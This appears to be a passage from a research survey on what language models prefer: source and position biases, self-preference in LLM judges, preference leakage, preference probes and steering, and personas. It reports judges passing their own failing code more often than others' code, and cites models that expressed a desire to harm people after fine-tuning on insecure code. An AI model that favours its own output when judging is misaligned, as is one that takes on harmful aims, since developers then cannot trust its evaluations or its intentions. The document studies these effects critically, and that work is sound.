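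The comparison with people favours the models because Moore and colleagues used a model's probabilities for each answer but counted a person's answer as 100% yes or 100% no. A person who says yes to one question and no to the next gets the maximum inconsistency score, while a model that moves from 60% yes to 40% yes gets a much lower one. This may also help explain why base models looked so consistent, because a model that gives every answer a probability of 50% would score as perfectly consistent without having a view.

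### Recent models and their behaviour

Newer models still choose coherently between pairs of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility method on seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But when the researchers used these rankings in behavioural experiments, they found a gap between what the models ranked highly and what motivated them.

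Coherent answers to hypothetical questions are therefore poor evidence of what a model will work towards. *Mind the Gap* found that the question format, such as whether neutral replies are allowed, also affects comparisons between a model's answers and its behaviour. Tests with real tasks avoid part of the problem. Wang and colleagues had models choose between a short and a long version of the same task and then complete the one they chose. Models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, so they weren't just minimising the length of their answers.

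All 20 models in that study, from ten providers, had similar preferences over questions and professional tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found the same convergence in hypothetical choices, with larger models having more similar utilities. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences emergent, meaning that the training objectives don't easily explain them. Shared data and similar post-training could both produce the agreement.

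### The same text under another source's name

Song and colleagues' search agents favoured some shops and websites over others. An earlier study, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve models from six providers for such preferences among news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops. The researchers showed the models two items with the same meaning, each attributed to a different source, and asked them to choose the better one. For news, this meant the story with higher journalistic standards. The researchers controlled for the order of the two items.

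Several models, mainly the larger ones, consistently favoured particular sources even though the content was equivalent. Where preferences were strong, the models largely agreed on the ranking, with CNN and the BBC high and Fox News low. Preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time on health topics and 19% on computer vision.

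As with the shops, a source's reputation can be relevant evidence, so favouring a respected medical journal may be sound reasoning. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its handle on X. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently when the prompt gave its founding date instead of the number of years. Models' answers when asked to compare sources directly often did not match their choices between articles. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing articles.

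The researchers then used real news about 3,855 events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often even when the sources were hidden, and showing the sources increased the imbalance. When the researchers swapped the source labels, the models' choices shifted with the labels, and they chose right-leaning articles more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the imbalance worse.

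Telling the model what to prioritise worked better in a separate test with Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. It may be easier for a model to follow a stated criterion than to disregard a source it favours, but the two tests also used different options and prompts.

Khan, Amani and colleagues say they did not determine what caused the ranking. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining datasets, but the counts didn't explain the ranking. For example, Fox News had many such mentions and the BBC had few. The counts didn't distinguish praise from criticism, though, so pretraining text could still be responsible. Post-training also plays a part, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had markedly different preferences from a model in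 the same family that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning examples.

### Favouring a letter or a position

Some preferences don't depend on the content of the options. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (2024) tested video-language models, which answer questions about videos, on multiple-choice questions whose answer options were left blank. One model, Video-LLaVA, overwhelmingly chose the second option, and another favoured the last.

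A habit of this kind can make a model less accurate when the options do have content. The system in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions about scientific papers, chose D too often. The researchers asked each question three times, moving the answer texts between the letters, and took a majority vote. Accuracy on 50 test questions rose from 84% to 92%, which is four more correct answers. The vote can reduce the bias, but D was the last option in every version, so the results don't show whether the model favoured the letter or the position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D, and there too it is unclear whether the letter or the position was the cause.

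Removing the letters can help separate the two explanations. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports that doing so notably reduced the bias in most of the models tested, so the letters were often part of the cause. Exceptions included Llama 2 70B on questions with three options.

A preference for certain letters can come from training data. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with RL on questions with either two or ten options, then tested them on ten-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to J. Training with two options pushed the models' choices towards A and B, while training with ten spread them almost evenly. The original models' choices fell in between. In Liu and colleagues' opinion experiments, models similarly learned option numbers along with the opinions.

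### Why the network treats early tokens differently

The order of the options can matter even when the data is balanced. Most language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector and update it over many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes a weighted average of information from other tokens into this vector. A rule called the causal mask allows each token to use only itself and earlier tokens. Without this rule, the model could see the token it is being trained to predict.

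The mask gives early tokens more routes to the end of the text. If there are three tokens and each gives equal weight to all the tokens it may use, then after one layer the third token's vector contains a third of each original vector. The second token's vector is half the first token's original vector and half its own, and the first token's vector is unchanged. When the third token averages all three vectors in the second layer, the first token's share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%.

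Real transformers also carry part of each vector unchanged from one layer to the next, through a residual connection. The table shows what share of the third token's vector comes from each of the first three tokens, without this carry-over and with half of each vector carried over.

| Layers | Attention alone | Half carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
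| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With attention alone, the first token eventually has all the influence. When the carry-over is included, the last token keeps a large share for longer, and the middle token has the least influence by the second layer. The calculation uses no training data and doesn't depend on which words are at the three positions.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives the general result that the mask favours earlier positions more strongly as layers are added. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) gives the same explanation and notes that early tokens often receive very high attention even when their meaning is irrelevant. Position encodings, which mark each token's position, can counteract the mask by reducing attention to distant tokens, but they only partly offset it in the first paper's experiments. According to *Eliminating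 Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), the mask and the position encodings are the only sources of position bias in the architecture, because the other components process text the same way wherever it appears.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines the effects of the mask, the position encodings and the carry-over. It often predicts that tokens at the beginning and end have the most influence, which could help explain why models make poor use of information in the middle of long texts. The researchers compared the predictions with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Estimating the carry-over in each layer reduced the average error by about 85% compared with ignoring it or treating it as fixed.

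A model could reject the first option even if that option had the most influence on its output. Training affects which position or letter a model favours. In the RL experiment with two and ten options, each model's favoured letters changed although its architecture stayed the same. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests of finished models, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B when neither outcome clearly won.

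## Tests of finished models: whether they favour familiar text and their own

A judge model's choice between two texts can depend on their order and wording. One hypothesis is that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, so the hypothesis also predicts self-preference, where a judge tends to rate its own answers above equally good answers from others, even without knowing who wrote them.

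### The case for familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) made an influential case for this hypothesis in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models, and had eight of the models in the set judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Three models had negative differences, meaning they agreed with people more often when people preferred the other model's answer.

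This measure can exaggerate self-preference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs (87.6%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012 (89.9%), only 2.3 percentage points more often. If GPT-4's answer were really better in every pair, a perfect judge would agree with people on the 1,960 pairs where they preferred it and disagree on the other 278, where they were mistaken. That judge would get the highest possible self-preference score, 1.

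To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was also about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. The researchers concluded that self-preference may just be a side effect of familiarity. However, they could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test this explanation on the model with the strongest self-preference. The result is also a correlation, and low-perplexity answers may differ in length, format or clarity.

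### Machine-written text in search results

A stronger test changes a text's perplexity while keeping its meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did this with search models, which score how relevant a document is to a query. Developers build many of these from BERT or similar language models, which learn in pretraining to fill in missing words. Such search models often rank a machine-rewritten document above the human original even when the content is equivalent, a tendency researchers call source bias.

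Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B rewrite documents at different temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which the search models tended to score as more relevant. For one of them, ANCE, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was below −0.8 in all three document collections.

Comparing unrelated documents would be misleading, because a document's meaning affects both its perplexity and its relevance. The researchers therefore used a method called instrumental variables, with the document's source, human or machine, as the instrument. Rewriting changes the perplexity but is supposed to leave the meaning alone. If so, any difference in score between the two versions must come from perplexity. They first predict perplexity from the source and then predict the score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, this amounts to

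effect of perplexity = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity),

where each term is an average. If rewriting lowers perplexity by 10 and raises the score by 0.5, for example, the estimated effect is −0.05 per unit of perplexity.

Across six search models and three collections, the estimate was negative in 16 of 18 cases and statistically significant in 10. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, but a small difference in score can change the order of two equally relevant documents.

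The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that rewriting affects the score only through perplexity. If rewriting also makes a document clearer or brings its wording closer to typical queries, the method counts those benefits as effects of perplexity. The temperature experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because it compares machine rewrites with one another, although a higher temperature can also introduce mistakes.

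Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In a simplified network, the gradients of the word-prediction and retrieval errors are positively correlated, so a change that makes a document's words easier to predict tends to make the document look more relevant. This could explain an earlier finding that better search models often have a stronger source bias. The derivation applies to search models that average their token vectors, so it doesn't directly explain the verdicts of chat models.

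### Comparing judges with gold judgments

A strong model may give its own answers high scores because they are good. To separate quality from self-preference, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's verdicts with gold judgments, which are estimates of which answer is better, made by combining the verdicts of three models from other families (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The self-preference score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the gold judgment picks it.

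In one test, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged its own answers against the other's on 500 requests. The table shows how often each model's answers won.

| Judge | Qwen's answer | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gold judgment | 54.5% | 45.5% |

Qwen slightly underrates its own answers, with a self-preference score of 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 percentage points, even though it picks them more often than Llama does. Llama overrates its own, with a score of 50.0 − 45.5 = +4.5 points, although its 50% rate looks neutral.

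The score also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Chen and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula and add a bias b to the quality difference δ. With b = 0.5, a judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50% when the two answers are equally good, a score of 12 points. When its own answer is much better, with δ = 3, the same bias raises the probability only from 95% to 97%, a score of 2 points.

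Poor judgement can also look like self-preference. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points for self-preference against Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But if the small model's answers won only 8.3% of the gold judgements, a judge choosing at random would also score 41.7, because it would pick its own answer half of the time.

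The gold judgments are imperfect too. They matched human annotators' choices on 74 of 100 pairs, and all three gold judges are language models that may share preferences with the models they evaluate.

Part of the measured bias seems to come from style. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style, the Llama 3.1 8B base model's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70B base model's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, since the rewritten answers no longer have their authors' usual wording. However, the stronger model may also have improved the weaker answers, and a smaller quality gap would lower the score of even a judge choosing at random.

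### Self-preference with objective criteria

Some tasks don't need gold judgments because a program can check the answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether outputs met individual criteria. In LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, each criterion was a test that the code had to pass. In IFEval, the criteria were instructions such as using no commas.

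The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by its average rate for failures by models from other families. If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of the others', the ratio is 1.5. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was significantly above 1 for 8 of the 12 judges, and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.

GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so that ratio reflects a rare kind of mistake. The failures of models that program well are also harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues controlled for this by grouping the outputs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This does not establish a preference, because GPT-5 may misinterpret a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges the result. Averaging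 over all the judges does not correct for a mistake that only one of them makes.

To test the familiarity hypothesis, Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs by their perplexity for each of nine open judges. If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be about 1 among outputs with similar perplexity. They also asked each judge whether it had written the output. HealthBench, the third benchmark in the table, consists of medical conversations with more subjective criteria. Its reference is a majority vote of five models.

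| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own output recognised | Own output not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The clearest evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation comes from LiveCodeBench, where the ratio is 1.48 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The excess is small on HealthBench and absent on IFEval. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. Each quarter also covers a wide range of familiarity, so a judge's own outputs may still have been more familiar than the others in the same quarter.

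Self-preference was stronger when the judge recognised its own output, especially on LiveCodeBench. But a judge might identify code as its own because the code looks correct, in which case recognition would not cause the favourable verdict. Researchers could test this by telling a judge in some trials that it wrote an output, and in others that another model wrote the same output.

### Judges that favour their students

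A judge can also favour answers it didn't write, if they come from a model trained on the judge's answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the fine-tuned models in pairs.

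The preference leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges, and 40% when Gemini judges, each student's average win rate is 50%. Each student's win rate is 10 points above that average when its own teacher judges, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. The table gives the average scores on two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

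| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both large effects involve Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama hardly favoured their own students over each other's. These two models may have similar tastes or similar writing styles, but the scores don't show which. The scores also don't show which judge in a pair is more biased, because they include no independent measure of quality.

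The scores rose with the share of the students' training data that came from the teacher, which is evidence that the data helps cause the favouritism. Students may learn features of the teacher's style that also influence the teacher's judgements. Li and colleagues report that the judges had difficulty recognising their students' answers, so this form of favouritism doesn't seem to depend on recognition. Familiarity could explain it, but the main comparison did not isolate that effect because it did not hold perplexity constant.

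A developer who avoids using a model to grade itself may still get a biased result if the judge wrote some of the tested model's training data. The result may also be biased if the two models belong to the same family or if one was built from the other.

### A preference for English

Text in a language that is rare in the training data should be less familiar, so comparing languages also tests the hypothesis. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language, and were told to ignore the language. The researchers measured the preference for English by how much more accurate a judge was when the correct answer was in English.

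Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus 14B, a multilingual judge, almost always favoured the language of the question.

M-Prometheus's preference for an answer had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, so perplexity alone accounts for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. Adding language to a regression that already included perplexity improved its predictions, most of all for less common languages such as Yoruba.

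Familiarity may still matter more than these figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style before measuring perplexity, and they acknowledge that errors in this step could understate the importance of perplexity and overstate that of language. Some judges also performed close to chance in Yoruba and Swahili. A judge that handles one language poorly may choose the answer in a language it handles better, and that choice reflects limited competence as much as preference.

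### Predictable writers and judges

If post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also make the model favour predictable writing when it judges text, especially if human raters favour typical text, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this by following two model families from base model through SFT and DPO: OLMo 2 7B, which also had a final RL stage, and Zephyr, an assistant built on Mistral 7B.

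Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To compare the writers, the researchers used the other family's base model to measure each story's surprise, the logarithm of its perplexity. Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family, in both orders. The researchers asked which story was better and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B". They then estimated how the probability of picking a story changed with its surprise, adjusting for length and this time measuring surprise with the base model of the family that wrote the story.

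In the table, a negative number in the last column means the judge favours predictable stories. The values are percentage points for each additional unit of surprise per token.

| Checkpoint | Surprise of its stories, compared with base | Effect of surprise on its choices |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | – | −5.7 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | −9.2% | −4.8 |
| OLMo 2 DPO | −7.0% | −6.4 |
| OLMo 2 final | −7.7% | −6.9 |
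| Zephyr base | – | +2.4 |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +2.3 |
| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +7.6 |

The writing became more predictable in both families, mostly during SFT, but the judges' preference for predictable stories hardly increased. The stories in a typical pair that OLMo 2 judged differed by 0.40 units of surprise, and the base model favoured the more predictable one by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for the final model. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a larger change. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculate an upper bound on the change of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most, so OLMo 2's small initial preference could have roughly doubled.

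A more basic problem with the design is that the two stories in each pair came from different training stages, and the more predictable one was usually from a later stage. A judge might favour it because it was better written, or favour the other for some unrelated reason. The judges also never read stories from their own model family, so the experiment tests for a preference for predictable text, not self-preference.

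The researchers tried to make pairs of stories that differed only in predictability, but they could not reliably separate it from quality. Raising the temperature produced less predictable stories, some of which contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge that favours predictable (low-perplexity) text may sometimes be right.

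The wording of the question affected the models' choices much more than the text's predictability did. When the researchers asked which text was "better", every checkpoint preferred a story to the same words in random order at least 88% of the time. When they asked which was "more creative", every post-trained checkpoint failed this check, and Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

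### How often names appear in pretraining

OLMo's training data are public, which allows a more direct test than perplexity, since perplexity doesn't show what made a text familiar to a model. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of that data. They then asked OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B which of two names was more popular, and used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into rankings.

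The rankings correlated with the counts at 0.737 for the smaller model and 0.795 for the larger one. Wikipedia page views, an outside measure of popularity, correlated with the counts at 0.755. Models could therefore learn what is popular from how often names appear in their training data, much as reward models may learn to favour frequent words.

However, "explains" is too strong a word for these results. The reported correlations compare the counts with the models' rankings and with the page views, but they don't compare the rankings with the page views. They therefore cannot show whether a model follows exposure when exposure and real popularity disagree. The overall correlations are also high partly because the researchers selected the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names of each type from a larger sample. Within these groups, the correlations for the larger model were 0.509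 and 0.308.

The models were also answering a factual question, and a model that correctly says Nike is more popular than Brooks has not shown a preference for Nike. In Parikh's brand study, models usually named a market leader but picked a smaller brand after making recommendations, so frequent exposure cannot be the only influence on their choices.

### How much familiarity explains

Familiarity probably contributes to many of these preferences, but it does not fully account for self-preference or the preference for English. The best causal evidence comes from search models, where the effect is weak and the estimate of its size depends on a strong assumption. For chat models, researchers have not established how much of self-preference would disappear if answers were equally familiar. A convincing test would have a model compare its own answers with other models' answers that independent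 judges rate as equally good and that have the same perplexity for the model. If it still preferred its own, there would have to be another explanation, such as recognition or a stylistic feature that perplexity does not measure. In programming and other tasks with correct answers, the test would also need to rule out the possibility that the model favours its own wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes when judging as when writing.

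## Looking for preferences inside the model

Behavioural tests often leave several explanations for the same choice, as when a model acting as a judge picks its own answer. Even an exhaustive token search of a reward model doesn't show how the network computes its scores. With an open model, researchers can also examine the activations, the vectors of numbers that the network computes for each token as it produces its output.

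### Probes and steering

In Gemma 3 27B, each token has a vector of 5,376 numbers at every layer. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some property from such a vector. To predict the utility of a task, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted utility = w · x + b,

where x is the vector of activations, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. Researchers find w and b by regression on tasks whose utilities they already know, then check the predictions on other tasks. If the predictions are good, w is a preference vector.

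For example, suppose each token has only two activations, and let w = (0.5, −0.2) and b = 0.1. A task with activations (2, 1) has a predicted utility of 0.9, and a task with activations (1, 3) has a predicted utility of 0.

Steering adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs. Adding 2w to the second task's activations gives (2, 2.6), which raises its predicted utility from 0 to 0.58. This increase follows from the arithmetic for any w, so it is not evidence about the model. The test is whether the model now chooses the second task more often.

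### A probe for task preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a preference vector in Gemma 3 27B and in Qwen3.5 122B, a larger open model. They collected 6,000 tasks from five public datasets, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that put values in conflict. The model saw two tasks at a time in random order and chose which one to complete. The researchers used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit a utility for each task from these choices.

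They then gave the model each task separately and recorded its activations at the boundary between the user's message and the reply. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to tune its settings and kept 1,000 for testing. In a harder test, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained on 13 and predicted utilities for tasks in the remaining topic. The table gives the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities.

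| Model | New tasks | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.87 accounts for about 75% of the variation in utility. The vector depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When the researchers left out one dataset at a time and retrained the probe, the new vector's cosine similarity to the original ranged from 0.71 to 0.96.

### More than the topic

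A probe could predict a model's choices without detecting its preferences. If a model likes fiction and dislikes harmful requests, a probe that detects only the topic will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text. This probe predicted the same utilities less accurately than the probes on Gemma and Qwen did, and the gap widened on new topics.

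This comparison makes it unlikely that topic is the whole explanation, but the encoder is an imperfect control because it may represent how good or bad something is as well as its topic. In one test, it separated harmful requests from benign ones better than the preference vector did.

A more convincing test changes the preference while keeping the task fixed. The researchers added an instruction such as "you adore cheese" and measured how much the model's choices and the probe's predictions changed. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character a like or dislike. Out of 50 tasks, the probe's prediction changed most for the relevant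 one in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The vector also separated true statements from false ones. In Gemma, the average true statement scored 1.9 standard deviations above the average false one, but when the model was told to play a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher on average. Favouring true statements mostly reflects competence, so the vector may represent something broader than taste, such as what counts as a good response in the current context.

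### Moving a choice from 1% to 99%

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. At the highest strength they report, the added vector was 6% as long as an average activation vector in that layer. The probability of choosing a task was about 1% when they subtracted the vector from its tokens and added it to the other's, and about 99% when they did the opposite. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

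Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector reliably made the model less likely to choose a task, but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase.

The 1% and 99% figures slightly overstate the effect, because the researchers extended the range of strengths after seeing results from these pairs. Some tasks had also appeared in the smaller test they used to choose the layer. But these choices can hardly explain an effect this large.

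More seriously, the method failed on Qwen. At a strength of 5%, steering moved Gemma's choices by 94 percentage points and Qwen's by at most 6, although the probe was more accurate on Qwen. Much greater strengths didn't help. The Qwen test used only ten pairs, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious. Qwen3.5 122B sends each token through only some parts of its network, and Gilg and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary steering works less well in such models.

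### What probes and steering can prove

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the model's preferences, but the network may not use that information when it chooses. A thermometer outside a house predicts how much heating the house will need, but warming it does not turn the heating down if a different thermometer controls the boiler. The Qwen model may not use the information the probe found, or the researchers may not have found the right way to steer it.

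Successful steering proves that adding the vector can change a choice, but not that the model normally uses the vector to choose. A large enough artificial change to the activations could affect the choice through a mechanism the model rarely uses. To test whether Gemma relies on the vector, Gilg and colleagues removed the vector's component from every token's activations. The model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions had a larger effect, leaving between 75% and about 96% of choices unchanged.

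| Test | What success shows | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict utilities with a probe | The information is present | Correlation 0.87 | Correlation 0.94 |
| Steer with the vector | The vector can change choices | 94-point change | At most a 6-point change |
| Remove the vector | Choices depend on the vector | Almost no change | – |

The preference vector is therefore sufficient to control Gemma's choices but not necessary for them, most likely because the network spreads the information over many directions. When the researchers removed the vector and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, but its accuracy collapsed on new ones. So Gilg and colleagues claim only that a preference vector exists, not that it is the only one.

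Another experiment used the model's own activations instead of an artificial vector. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, then copied them into a run that showed the same two tasks in the opposite order. Copying them at every layer changed the choice in 57% of cases. Copying at a single layer worked best in layers 28 to 34 and had almost no effect from layer 35 onward, by which point the network seems to have used the information. This is better evidence about how Gemma normally chooses, though the activations partly carry a preferred position rather than a preferred task.

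### The same vector under different personas

All of these utilities describe the model in its default persona, a helpful assistant. A persona is the character a model plays, and a prompt can change it. Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, a contrarian, and an evil character who enjoys suffering, and measured each persona's utilities over the same 6,000 tasks.

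The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. If the assistant's preference vector represented only what the assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona should be about equally poor. But when the researchers applied the same vector to activations recorded while Gemma played the evil persona, its predictions correlated at +0.24 with that persona's utilities. The weights had not changed, so this difference must have come from the activations.

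The same pattern appeared in all 42 combinations of one persona's probe with another persona's activations. The predictions were closer to the second persona's utilities than the two personas' similarity would imply. The assistant's vector could also steer the other six personas. On average, it moved their choices from about 5% to 95%, and it could make the evil persona choose a helpful task.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that personas share part of their representation of preference. The shared part is limited, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The probes are also strongly biased toward the persona they were trained on. When the researchers excluded the assistant and applied one persona's probe to another, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of the persona used for training, but only 0.43 with those of the persona the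 model was playing. A developer who used such a probe on an unfamiliar persona would mostly see the preferences of the original persona.

A further test compared 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics. The researchers placed a reply that carried out each request in the model's turn and applied the probe at the end of the reply. Harmless replies scored 4.5 points higher with the assistant, but harmful replies scored 1.2 points higher with the evil persona. The text encoder's scores did not reverse in this way, but neither did Qwen's. Gemma's reversed at the end of the reply but not at the end of the user's message.

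Evidence from personas created by fine-tuning is mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the default model's probe predicted the utilities of 11 fine-tuned characters better than the characters' similarity to the default model did. In Qwen3.5 122B, probes did not transfer in either direction between the default model and a fine-tuned sadistic persona, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. The two tests differ in model, size and training data, so they can't show whether large models keep personas more separate or whether this particular training created a new representation.

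These results affect how to interpret every preference in the earlier tests. When Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o values one outcome above another, they have measured the preferences of the character GPT-4o plays by default. Gemma's utilities barely change when a prompt tells it only that it is a helpful assistant (they had a correlation of 0.975 with those measured without a prompt), but a prompt that assigns another character can reverse many of them. It is therefore safer to attribute a preference to a model in a particular role than to the model as a whole.

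Some people imagine that a single hidden agent plays all the personas for its own purposes. If so, the probes' predictions might have leaned towards one common set of preferences, most obviously the assistant's. Gilg and colleagues checked for this and found that the predictions leaned slightly more towards the mathematician than towards the assistant. This is only weak evidence against a hidden agent, because a linear probe trained on task choices might not detect one.

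### Preferences as traits of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues, as several earlier writers had suggested, that a model learns personas and their preferences during pretraining. To predict text written by and about people, a model has to learn how different characters behave, including what they want. Pretraining therefore produces a large repertoire of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, a model's preferences are mostly those that its pretraining data would lead it to expect from such a character.

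The account also predicts what a model learns from a training example. The example counts as evidence about the kind of character who would give that reply:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character).

Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant it is portraying is competent and honest, and a 1% probability that it is malicious. The model then trains on a reply containing code with a hidden security flaw. If a malicious assistant would write such code half the time and an honest one 1% of the time, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises to 34% after one such reply and 96% after two. Real training adjusts parameters gradually and doesn't calculate these probabilities, but the calculation shows how training on a narrow habit could change a whole set of preferences.

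Marks and colleagues cite work in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people. Training on the same replies did not have this effect when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code. The formula explains why, since an honest assistant would also write flawed code if a user asked for it, so the reply is weak evidence about the assistant's character. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

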